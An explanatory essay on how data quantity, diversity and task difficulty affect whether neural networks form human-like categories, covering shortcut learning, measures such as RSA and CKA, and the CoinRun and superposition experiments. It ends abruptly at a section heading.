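# How data quantity and task difficulty affect whether neural networks learn human categories

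## What it means for a network's concepts to match human categories

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. When researchers train one to label photographs, it comes to treat some photographs as alike and others as different. These internal groupings may match the categories people use, such as "dog" or "waterbird", or they may differ from them and still produce the right labels. Whether they match depends partly on how many examples the network was trained on, how much the examples varied, how finely people had labelled them and how hard the task was.

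A network can label pictures correctly without using the category a person would use. Suppose every waterbird in a collection of photographs sits on water and every landbird on land. A network that sorts the pictures by the animal will get the same score as one that sorts them by background texture, such as ripples or leaves. The two rules give different answers only for pictures like a duck in a forest. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested this with CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with captions. They trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP using only birds in their usual surroundings, then tested it on a set in which half the birds were in the wrong surroundings. The classifier got 62.4% right overall but only 24.5% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When they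 first retrained CLIP to represent a bird the same way whatever the background, the same procedure scored 94.2% overall and 91.8% on the worst combination.

### Training, representations and shortcuts

A neural network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit adds up the activity of the units below it, in proportions fixed by the network's weights, and passes on the result. The weights start out random. During training, the network guesses what a photograph shows, and an algorithm measures the error (the "loss") and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the guesses are good. The pattern of activity that a photograph produces in the layers, treated as a list of numbers (a vector), is the network's *representation* of that photograph. A *feature* is a property of the input that this activity tracks, such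 as a curved edge or a patch of green. A *learned concept* is a direction, unit or cluster in the representation that responds to one kind of thing. Learned concepts form without anyone specifying them, because they help reduce the loss, and they may not be the ones a person would have chosen.

Most current systems learn in two stages. *Pretraining* on a very large general dataset, such as captioned images or text from the web, teaches the network a wide range of features. A much smaller set of labelled examples then teaches it a particular job. The simplest way to do the second stage is to fit a *linear readout*, a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts the label, without changing the network itself. Zaazou and Thomas fitted a readout of this kind to CLIP. They also found that CLIP's vector for an object in a scene lies close to the sum of its vectors for the object and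 for the background (a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction). So CLIP probably represented the bird well, and the readout failed because nothing in the labels favoured using the bird over the water to predict them.

A network *overfits* when it learns rules that work on the training pictures but not on a test set held back from training, for instance by memorising individual cases. A *shortcut* works on the test set too and fails only when circumstances change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the positions changed, because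 it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures, so those pictures contain no information about which rule people had in mind.

Networks trained on photographs can learn to identify an object from its background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pictures with the object removed, and the networks still chose the right one of nine classes about 40–50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found that models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, they pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds, and accuracy fell in all 35 models they tested, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the most related backgrounds to the least. When shown a background with no object, six representative models picked the missing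 object's class, out of a thousand, 13.3% of the time on average. These results used a measure of relatedness taken from image classifiers. When the researchers instead ranked backgrounds by WordNet, a hierarchy of English words compiled by hand, the accuracy curve had a different shape. The networks apparently relate objects to backgrounds somewhat differently than WordNet does.

It is less clear which visual cue networks rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, rely mostly on local shape. Earlier tests had set the cues against each other. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, describe a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin that standard networks label "elephant", and a common conclusion was that image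 networks rely mainly on texture. Reliance on background texture is a fair description of what can go wrong with the birds, but not of how image networks work in general.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different internal concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take in a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, and that all draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures interactively. The others learned the finished image by ordinary training. Because the only possible inputs are positions on a grid, one can display each hidden unit's behaviour as a picture. The Picbreeder network had close to one component for each regularity in the image, whereas the ordinarily trained networks split single regularities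 into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. The comparison shows that a network's performance alone cannot establish whether its concepts match ours, but it is a toy case, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, and how far it applies to large models is an open question.

### The levels of human categories

Looking for human categories inside a network requires some idea of what to look for, and these categories vary in how general they are. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, distinguished superordinate categories such as furniture, basic ones such as chair, and subordinate ones such as kitchen chair. For animals, the levels would be animal, dog and beagle, although Rosch and colleagues left "animal" out of their test items because English speakers often use it to mean "mammal".

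They argued that the basic level is more than a convention, because attributes in the world come in bundles. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. They measured an attribute's *cue validity* for a category as P(category | attribute), the probability that something with the attribute belongs to the category. Adding up the cue validities of a category's attributes gives a total for the category, which is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. This total is higher for chair, a basic-level category, than for furniture or kitchen chair. Furniture has a low total because tables, lamps and chairs have few attributes in common. Kitchen chair has a low total because many of its attributes, such as a seat, legs and a back, are just as typical of a living-room chair and so are weak cues to it.

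To test the idea, Rosch and colleagues had 200 students list the attributes of 90 objects at the three levels. The basic level was the most inclusive one at which members of a category had many attributes in common. Further experiments found that it was also the most inclusive level at which people used the objects with similar movements and the objects had similar outlines. Children sorted and named things at this level earliest. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) asked how much the basic level depends on structure in the world and how much on the mind of the perceiver. If the world fixes the level, a capable neural network with enough varied data should arrive at roughly the same divisions as people, but if the perceiver's needs fix it, there is no particular reason to expect this of a network trained for a different task.

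A network can also match human categories at one level of abstraction but not at another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that image networks capture similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but capture broad relations, such as that between a dog and a fish, much less systematically. One standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. That network could still be good at naming lizards, but it would do badly at finding other animals if it were given a lizard as an example of "animal".

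### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), made a much-discussed guess about how concepts change as networks improve. He sketched it as a curve for a talk in about 2017, and Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The curve plots how easily people can interpret a model against the model's strength. In his sketch, interpretability starts high, since anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. It then drops into a "valley of confused abstractions", where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. It rises again as stronger models learn crisp, human-like concepts, and peaks at around human-level performance. Beyond that it falls, because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien to people.

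Readability differs somewhat from a match with human categories. A linear regression is readable but contains nothing like the concept of a dog. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan gave the reverse example of human brains, whose concepts other people find easy to understand but neuroscientists still struggle to recover from the wiring. Filan also thought the main evidence was weak. Stronger image classifiers do seem to have concepts closer to ours, but it is hard to reason about these apparent concepts with any confidence without knowing how a network constructs them.

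Olah later commented on a discussion post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, that people "shouldn't take this graph too seriously" and that it was a vague intuition which may or may not be true. He did think there was some empirical trend, based on observations he called neither rigorous nor systematic. By his account, a model with no hidden layer trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is easy to understand, but a model with one hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for MNIST or CIFAR, a dataset of small colour photographs, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, is noticeably easier to understand and has quite a few units that respond to something a person can name. InceptionV1, a later ImageNet network, is easier still.

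Olah listed several possible explanations and suspected that a mix of them was at work:

- Weak models cannot express the true concept, so they use a mixture of bad heuristics that is more complicated than the real thing. This was the original idea behind the curve.
- Small or easy datasets cause overfitting, which makes features harder to read. ImageNet is a harder dataset than MNIST, so its networks may overfit less. (An experiment with the video game CoinRun bears on this.)
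- Networks store features in *superposition*, meaning that they hold more features than they have units, so that single units respond to several unrelated things. For some reason the later image models may do less of it.
- The pattern may be peculiar to vision, or just to the models Olah was studying. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objects that among language models the tiny ones are fairly easy to read.

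Overfitting and superposition can also combine. A feature that detects one memorised case is almost never active, and rarely active features are ideal for storing in superposition because they seldom interfere with each other. An overfitted network might then look muddled because of how it packs its features, even if each feature would be simple on its own. Olah considers superposition the main cause in language models.

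Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If weak models lack capacity, a bigger model trained on the same data should have concepts that match human ones better. If the cause is overfitting, a bigger model trained on the same data might be no better or even worse, and the remedy is to change the data. If the cause is superposition, the models may already have the concepts, and people need better tools for separating them.

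### Five levers

Olah's observations cannot decide between these explanations, because almost everything changes between a digit classifier and InceptionV1. MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes; the standard ImageNet training set has more than a million in a thousand classes. At least five levers move together:

- The number of examples.
- Data diversity, or how much the examples vary in the respects that matter to a concept. A million photographs of ducks on ponds would be a lot of data with very little diversity.
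- Label granularity, or how finely the labels divide the data, from two broad classes to one class per item.
- Task difficulty, or how strongly the task restricts the networks that can solve it. Sorting birds that never leave their usual surroundings is easy in this sense, since a detector for water will do.
- Model size, usually a count of the weights.

Some experiments change one factor at a time. In a second version of the bird experiment, Zaazou and Thomas broke the link between bird and background in 5% of the training pictures. They used the same unmodified CLIP, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 24.5% to 61.6%. Adding more pictures of the usual pairings, such as ducks on ponds, could not have produced this gain, which fits the view of Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts do not disappear merely because a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.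 Model size and the amount of data may also have different effects. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a company's post about models designed to be interpretable, larger models separated human-understandable concepts more cleanly, while more data brought the models closer to people.

Plausible explanations based on data quantity or task difficulty can also turn out wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds than networks trained on their nine broad classes. Replacing a background typical of the correct class with a random one lowered accuracy by 6–14 percentage points for the ImageNet networks and 13–22 for the nine-class networks. ImageNet has finer labels and more images, but when they varied both in a preliminary test, they found no evidence that either explained the difference and left the cause as an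 open question.

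## How the match between networks and people is measured

To find out which of these factors matter, researchers need a score for how well a network's representations match people's. They use several, which can lead to quite different conclusions about the same network.

### What people find similar

People's mental representations can't be observed directly, so researchers usually compare networks with people's similarity judgements. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used collection of 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people. It draws on THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the nouns of American English. In each trial of an *odd-one-out task*, a person saw three objects and picked the one that fitted least, which shows that they found the other two most similar.

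Judging every possible set of three objects would take 1.06 billion trials, so Hebart and colleagues fitted a model to fill the gaps. It describes each object with 66 non-negative numbers, or dimensions, which together predict people's choices. The dimensions are interpretable. One is high for colourful things, for example, and another for animals. An earlier model, based on 1.46 million judgements, had 49 dimensions and predicted choices about as well. The extra judgements mainly helped with finer distinctions. Some dimensions that had mixed two properties, such as being a plant and being green, split into separate ones, and the newer model better predicted similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles on seven of eight other datasets. The human reference is therefore more reliable for broad distinctions than for fine ones.

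The model picks the same odd one out as a person 64% of the time, against 33% for guessing. This is close to the best score it could get, because people disagree with each other. Thirty people judged the same 1,000 sets of three, and Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used the most common answer among 29 of them to predict the remaining person's. The prediction was right 67.8% of the time, which is the *noise ceiling*, roughly the best score possible for a model that gives everyone the same answer. When Hebart and colleagues showed people the same three objects twice, people repeated their choice 86% of the time, although some may have remembered their first answer because the repeat came soon after. Much of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between people, and "human similarity" in these comparisons is an average over them.

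Brain recordings are an alternative to judgements. Hebart and colleagues showed THINGS photographs to three people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Four others saw them during MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing. Objects that people had judged similar also produced similar activity, mostly in higher visual areas and from about 80–100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The samples were small, but each person saw thousands of pictures and the main results largely held for each of them. A later analysis, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used the 66 dimensions to predict the fMRI responses directly.

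How similar two things seem also depends on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which people picked the odd one out of three images with a further image present. The three images showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The canoe and the cart are both vehicles, but the pictures of the dog and the cart both contain animals. When the further image was a deer, the human choice was the canoe, whereas a model that ignored the deer picked the dog. Born and colleagues then let the context image change how much each feature counted towards similarity, which raised agreement with people by about 8 to 9 percentage points across six image networks, compared with a fitted model without context.

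Part of that gain may come from how Born and colleagues built the test. The original participants had picked the two images most like a central one. Born and colleagues assumed that those two were also most like each other, but nobody had asked the participants that. Even so, the basic point that similarity depends on context has seemed right to methodologists for decades, and it limits what THINGS can show. THINGS averages over contexts by varying the third object at random, so a network could match the average and still differ from people in a particular context.

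 The psychologist Amos Tversky, for example, argued in 1977 that human judgements of similarity depend on context and can even be asymmetric.

### Representational similarity analysis

A network's vector for a dog may have a thousand entries, and a scan of someone looking at a dog may have many thousands of voxels, with no obvious way to tell which entry corresponds to which voxel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini addressed this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method, RSA, compares the relations between items instead of the vectors themselves:

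1. Present the same items to both systems.
2. For each system, calculate how dissimilar its responses to every pair of items are, and put the results in a table.
3. Correlate the two tables.

A common method is to define the dissimilarity of two activity patterns as 1 minus their correlation, then compare the network's table of dissimilarities with the human one by rank correlation. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses this method. When the human data are judgements rather than brain activity, the dissimilarities can come from people's choices.

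Suppose the items are a dog, a lizard, a fern and a car, and people's dissimilarities are as follows (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| People | Dog | Lizard | Fern | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Lizard | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fern | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

The network relies more on colour and background. It represents the lizard and the fern as close because both are green, and the dog and the car as fairly close because both often appear on streets:

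| Network | Dog | Lizard | Fern | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lizard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fern | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Car | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only six numbers in it count. Ranking them from most to least similar gives:

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for network | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
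| Dog–lizard | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lizard–fern | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog–fern | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog–car | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Lizard–car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fern–car | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With m pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71.

That is a fairly high score for a network that represents the dog as more similar to the car than to the lizard. RSA reduces all the pairs to one number, so agreement about distant pairs, such as the fern and the car, can hide a failure to group the animals. Rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the gaps, so the network's lizard–fern dissimilarity could be anything below 0.4 without changing the result. In its basic form, RSA counts every unit or voxel equally, whether or not it is relevant to the judgement. Networks that compute the same function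 can also get different RSA scores.

### Linear readouts

Researchers can also fit a linear readout to predict something about people, such as their rating of how animal-like each object is. Let X be a table with one row per object and one column per unit, and let y be the list of ratings. *Ridge regression*, a standard way to fit the weights w, minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

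where I is the identity matrix. The first term in the sum is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers then test the readout on objects they left out of the fit.

The penalty and the held-out test matter because networks often have more units than there are objects. An unpenalised readout can then usually fit any list of ratings perfectly, even random numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved a related result about similarity scores. If a score stays the same under any reversible linear remixing of a network's units, it cannot distinguish between any two representations that have as many independent dimensions as there are items.

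A readout doesn't measure how prominent a concept is. The difference between animals and plants might account for such a tiny fraction of a network's activity that the network represents lizards and ferns similarly, yet a readout could still use that difference to predict the ratings well. The same network would do well on a readout and badly on RSA, because the readout measures whether the information is available, while RSA measures how the network's space is laid out overall.

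For odd-one-out judgements, researchers often fit a whole matrix of weights, W, which remixes the units before they calculate similarities. If S is the resulting similarity between two objects, the predicted probability that people choose a from a, b and c is

P(a) = exp(S(b,c)/T) / Z,

where T controls how random the choices are, and Z adds up the same exponential for all three pairs so that the probabilities sum to 1. So a is the likely odd one out when b and c are similar. Most vision networks match people poorly without this fitting, and a fitted transformation narrows the gap, according to a survey of the field by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*.

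If fitting improves every network, the best fit may no longer identify the network most like people. Avitan and Golan tested this with simulated judgements, where they knew which network had produced them. They first fitted 20 vision networks to the THINGS judgements and adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match the disagreement between people. They then simulated judgements from one network at a time, fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch, and checked whether the network that had produced the judgements predicted them best.

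When 4.2 million artificial judgements were used for fitting, the network that had generated them was identified as the best match less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a more typical number, it was identified less than half the time, though still well above the 5% expected by chance. The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP was often the best match for data generated by other networks, and networks whose similarity structure changed most during fitting tended to be the hardest to identify. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgements.

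I take this mainly as a reason to be cautious about rankings. High accuracy after flexible fitting is still evidence that a network contains the information people use, but it is weak evidence that the network organises objects as people do. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulation, because the true "model", the human mind, is not among the candidates.

### CKA, neighbours and ratings

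*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is close to RSA, but it compares tables of similarities by their actual values instead of their ranks. Let X and Y hold two systems' responses to the same items, after subtracting each unit's average. The entries of XXᵀ are dot products between items, so this matrix is a similarity table, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the other system. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of the tables gives

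CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

which is 1 when the tables are proportional. Under certain conditions this is equivalent to a form of RSA that corrects for correlated entries, as *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes.

CKA doesn't change when the space is rotated or its overall scale changes, but it does change when one direction is stretched more than another. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is the right choice, because the directions in which activity varies most are similar across networks and carry useful information. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier measures failed to do. However, the directions with the most variation dominate the score, so a distinction that people care about barely affects it if that distinction makes up little of the network's activity.

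*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems, averaged over all items. In the four-object example with k = 1, the dog and the lizard are each other's nearest neighbours for people, while for the network the dog is nearest to the car and the lizard to the fern. The fern's nearest neighbour (the lizard) and the car's (the dog) are the same in both systems, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n items, or a third here. The measure ignores the distances themselves and everything beyond the kth neighbour.

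Some researchers instead ask people whether a feature is interpretable. They might show someone the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and ask what the pictures have in common, or test whether the person can predict which new pictures will activate it. Olah's impression that AlexNet has quite a few nameable units is an informal version of this. Such ratings leave out weaker activations, which may have nothing to do with the theme of the strongest ones. They also don't show whether the features together correspond to human categories, since a network could have hundreds of interpretable texture detectors and nothing for "animal". Superposition can make a network seem less interpretable than it is, because single units can look muddled even when directions across many units are clear.

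### Do the measures hold up?

The most prominent dispute about these measures is whether networks become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. An image and its caption are two views of the same world, so under this hypothesis a vision model and a language model should end up with similar representations even if neither was trained on the other's kind of data. Huh and colleagues compared models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

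This claim is about networks matching each other, and networks could in principle converge on groupings that people do not use. But the evidence for it relies on the same measures used to compare networks with people, so criticism of those measures applies to both kinds of comparison.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons bigger models get higher scores without being more alike. The first is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. CKA adds up squared quantities, so random coincidences do not cancel out. For two unrelated representations, the expected score grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, and some models in this test had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the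 other and report the best match. With models of 24 and 32 layers, there are 768 pairs that could match by chance, and deeper models have more.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random partner, and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores arise by chance. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below a threshold t, the calibrated score is

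(observed score − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if the observed score is below t. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if t is 0.1, but only 0.17 if t is 0.4.

Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA score and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the other global measures also lost most of their trend. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods (which items are near which) but not on the overall geometry.

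*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models have in common. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and across 204 pairs of models its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97. When the distances also had to agree, the trend with capability weakened at both the local and the global scale. The models seem to share which items are related, rather than how far apart they are.

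Even for the four invented objects, the score depends on the measure. Both systems' spanning trees consist of the links dog–lizard, lizard–fern and dog–car, so their overlap is a perfect 1, compared with 0.71 for RSA and 0.5 for nearest neighbours. Four items are far too few for a real comparison, but the example shows why a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

It is also unclear how fine-grained the shared structure is. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, although it held steady if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. In a large collection, the nearest image to a photograph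 of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might describe the same model of car from a different angle. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because matching the same number of neighbours among more items is a stricter test. I think this is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on the details within them. You and colleagues used the original 1,024 pairs, so their results do not settle how fine-grained the shared structure is.

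Koepke and colleagues also found that the link with capability levelled off for recent language models. The captions may partly explain this. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with noisier Wikipedia captions. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with agreement. Even with good captions, the overlap between vision and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

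Agreement depends on more than model size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million weights agreed with vision models more than a 72-billion-weight language model did (0.184 against 0.154). The smaller model was trained on text accompanying web images, with an objective other than predicting the next word. A trend with size among models that share a training method may therefore not hold for models trained differently.

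The strength of any claim that more data or a larger model brings a network closer to people depends on which measure the researchers used and whether they calibrated it. A better readout means that human-relevant information is easier to extract, but the overall layout of the network's representations may be no more human. A rise in raw CKA between models of different sizes means little without a shuffled baseline. Accuracy on the THINGS judgements should be compared with the 33% expected from guessing and the ceiling of about 68%.

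## When a network memorises cases instead of forming general concepts

A neural network can reduce its error on training examples by learning a feature that also works for new examples, such as the shape of a bird, or by storing the individual examples with their labels. Storing produces nothing like a human category. With only five photographs, however, it uses less of the network's capacity than a general bird detector, which takes many weights. Each further photograph adds to the capacity needed for storing, while a detector that already handles the new photograph needs no more than before. With enough photographs, the general feature uses less capacity than storing them all. Variety also matters, because a near-copy of a stored photograph takes almost no extra capacity to store.

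### The CoinRun experiment

Olah had suggested overfitting as one possible explanation for his curve, and in 2020 he helped direct an experiment that bears on it. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs to the right, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many different levels an agent (a network that plays the game) trains on.

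The researchers first trained an agent on an unlimited supply of levels. Its network outputs an action and an estimate of the chance of getting the coin. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found combinations of units that responded to things a person can name, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. To check that the agent used these features, they edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. The edited agent must have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws, because the original agent lost 32% of levels to them when they were invisible.

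An agent trained on only 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but fewer than two thirds of new ones. Its estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how long the level lasted. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

The researchers then trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two of the researchers rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense.

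| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (two runs) | Features judged interpretable (range of four ratings) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Success on new levels and interpretability both rise with the number of training levels, but not at the same rate. From 100 to 1,000 training levels, success improved by about 11 percentage points with no gain in interpretability. Most of the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels.

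The ratings are weak evidence for anything finer than the overall trend, and the researchers called the results "primarily illustrative". For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater called 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The raters did not know how many levels an agent had trained on, but could sometimes guess from how smooth its estimates were. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias.

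The researchers used the agents with limited levels to test the *diversity hypothesis*, which they had formed while studying the original agent. It holds that a network tends to develop features that people can interpret at some level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data is diverse enough at that level. The "only if" half assumes that a feature must be fairly general for a person to make sense of it, and that uniform data doesn't favour general features over memorised ones. The "if" half is looser because a feature must also be useful for the task, but the researchers expected diversity to be enough in most practical cases.

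The levels of abstraction explain why interpretable features were found only for objects. CoinRun randomises object positions, but it has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to memorise particular arrangements of colour. Its dynamics also follow a few simple rules, and the later layers seemed to mix objects in ways that were hard to decipher. If the hypothesis is right, a network could have a clear concept of a buzzsaw without clear concepts of an edge or of danger.

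To test this further, the researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, which should have made the low-level features clearer, but their feature visualisations were still meaningless clouds of colour. They suspected that the game is too easy to require much visual ability, whatever the artwork looks like, and that the effect of diversity depends on what the task demands. They considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also cannot separate diversity from quantity, because every extra level added both.

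### Storing examples as if they were features

A toy model gives a clearer view of what memorising looks like inside a network. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a small network to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into just two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each of the 10,000 numbers represents one feature of the input and is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example has about ten active features. The compressed version of an input x is h = Wx, and the reconstruction is

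x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W holds the weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features separately, so the network has to ignore most of them and store the rest in superposition.

The compressed vectors have only two entries, so one can plot them on a page. With a small training set, the network places the training examples at the corners of a regular polygon, one per corner, while the positions of the features show no clear pattern. The network stores examples as though they were features. This works because two examples rarely have active features in common and so hardly interfere with each other. With many thousands of examples, the network instead places five of the true features at the corners of a pentagon and largely leaves out the rest.

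Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the space an item has to itself as

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where hᵢ is the item's compressed vector and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For T examples in a regular polygon, each example's share is 2/T. As the training set grows, the shares of the examples shrink towards nothing and those of a few features jump up. In between, neither plot looks tidy, and the error on new data gets worse before it gets better. This pattern, in which more data or a bigger model temporarily hurts, is called *double descent*.

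Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main result, although general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. Jermyn also found that the switch to general features depended on how often each feature occurred. A stronger penalty on large weights did not make the switch happen with fewer examples, as it should have if the limit were how many examples the network could store before its weights grew too large. General features appeared once each had occurred roughly ten times, even when Jermyn made features much rarer or more common, although the pattern was less clean in networks that compressed to more than two numbers. A plausible reason is that the network cannot distinguish a feature from the examples that contain it until the feature has occurred in several different combinations. This implies that a very large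 dataset can still be too small for a rare concept.

A network can also memorise some cases while learning general features for others. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored that example in place of a fifth general feature and still learned the other four. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, found the same mixture in the kind of network behind image generators, which learns to remove noise from pictures. When they trained a two-layer network on five photographs of faces, its weights came to contain recognisable copies of the photographs. With 10,000 faces, the weights captured general patterns of variation instead. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that both kinds of solution exist, and that a network trained on a dataset with some duplicated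 images can store those images and learn general features for the rest.

The difference also appears in large image generators. A memorised image produces a "spiky" representation, in which a few units are extremely active, while a new image spreads activity over many units. By measuring only this spikiness in Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, Zhang and colleagues detected 96% of memorised images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. When they added the average representation of a style to an image's own, new images changed smoothly towards that style, whereas memorised ones barely changed at first, then changed abruptly. So a model may have usable concepts for some parts of its training data but not others.

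### The critical dataset size

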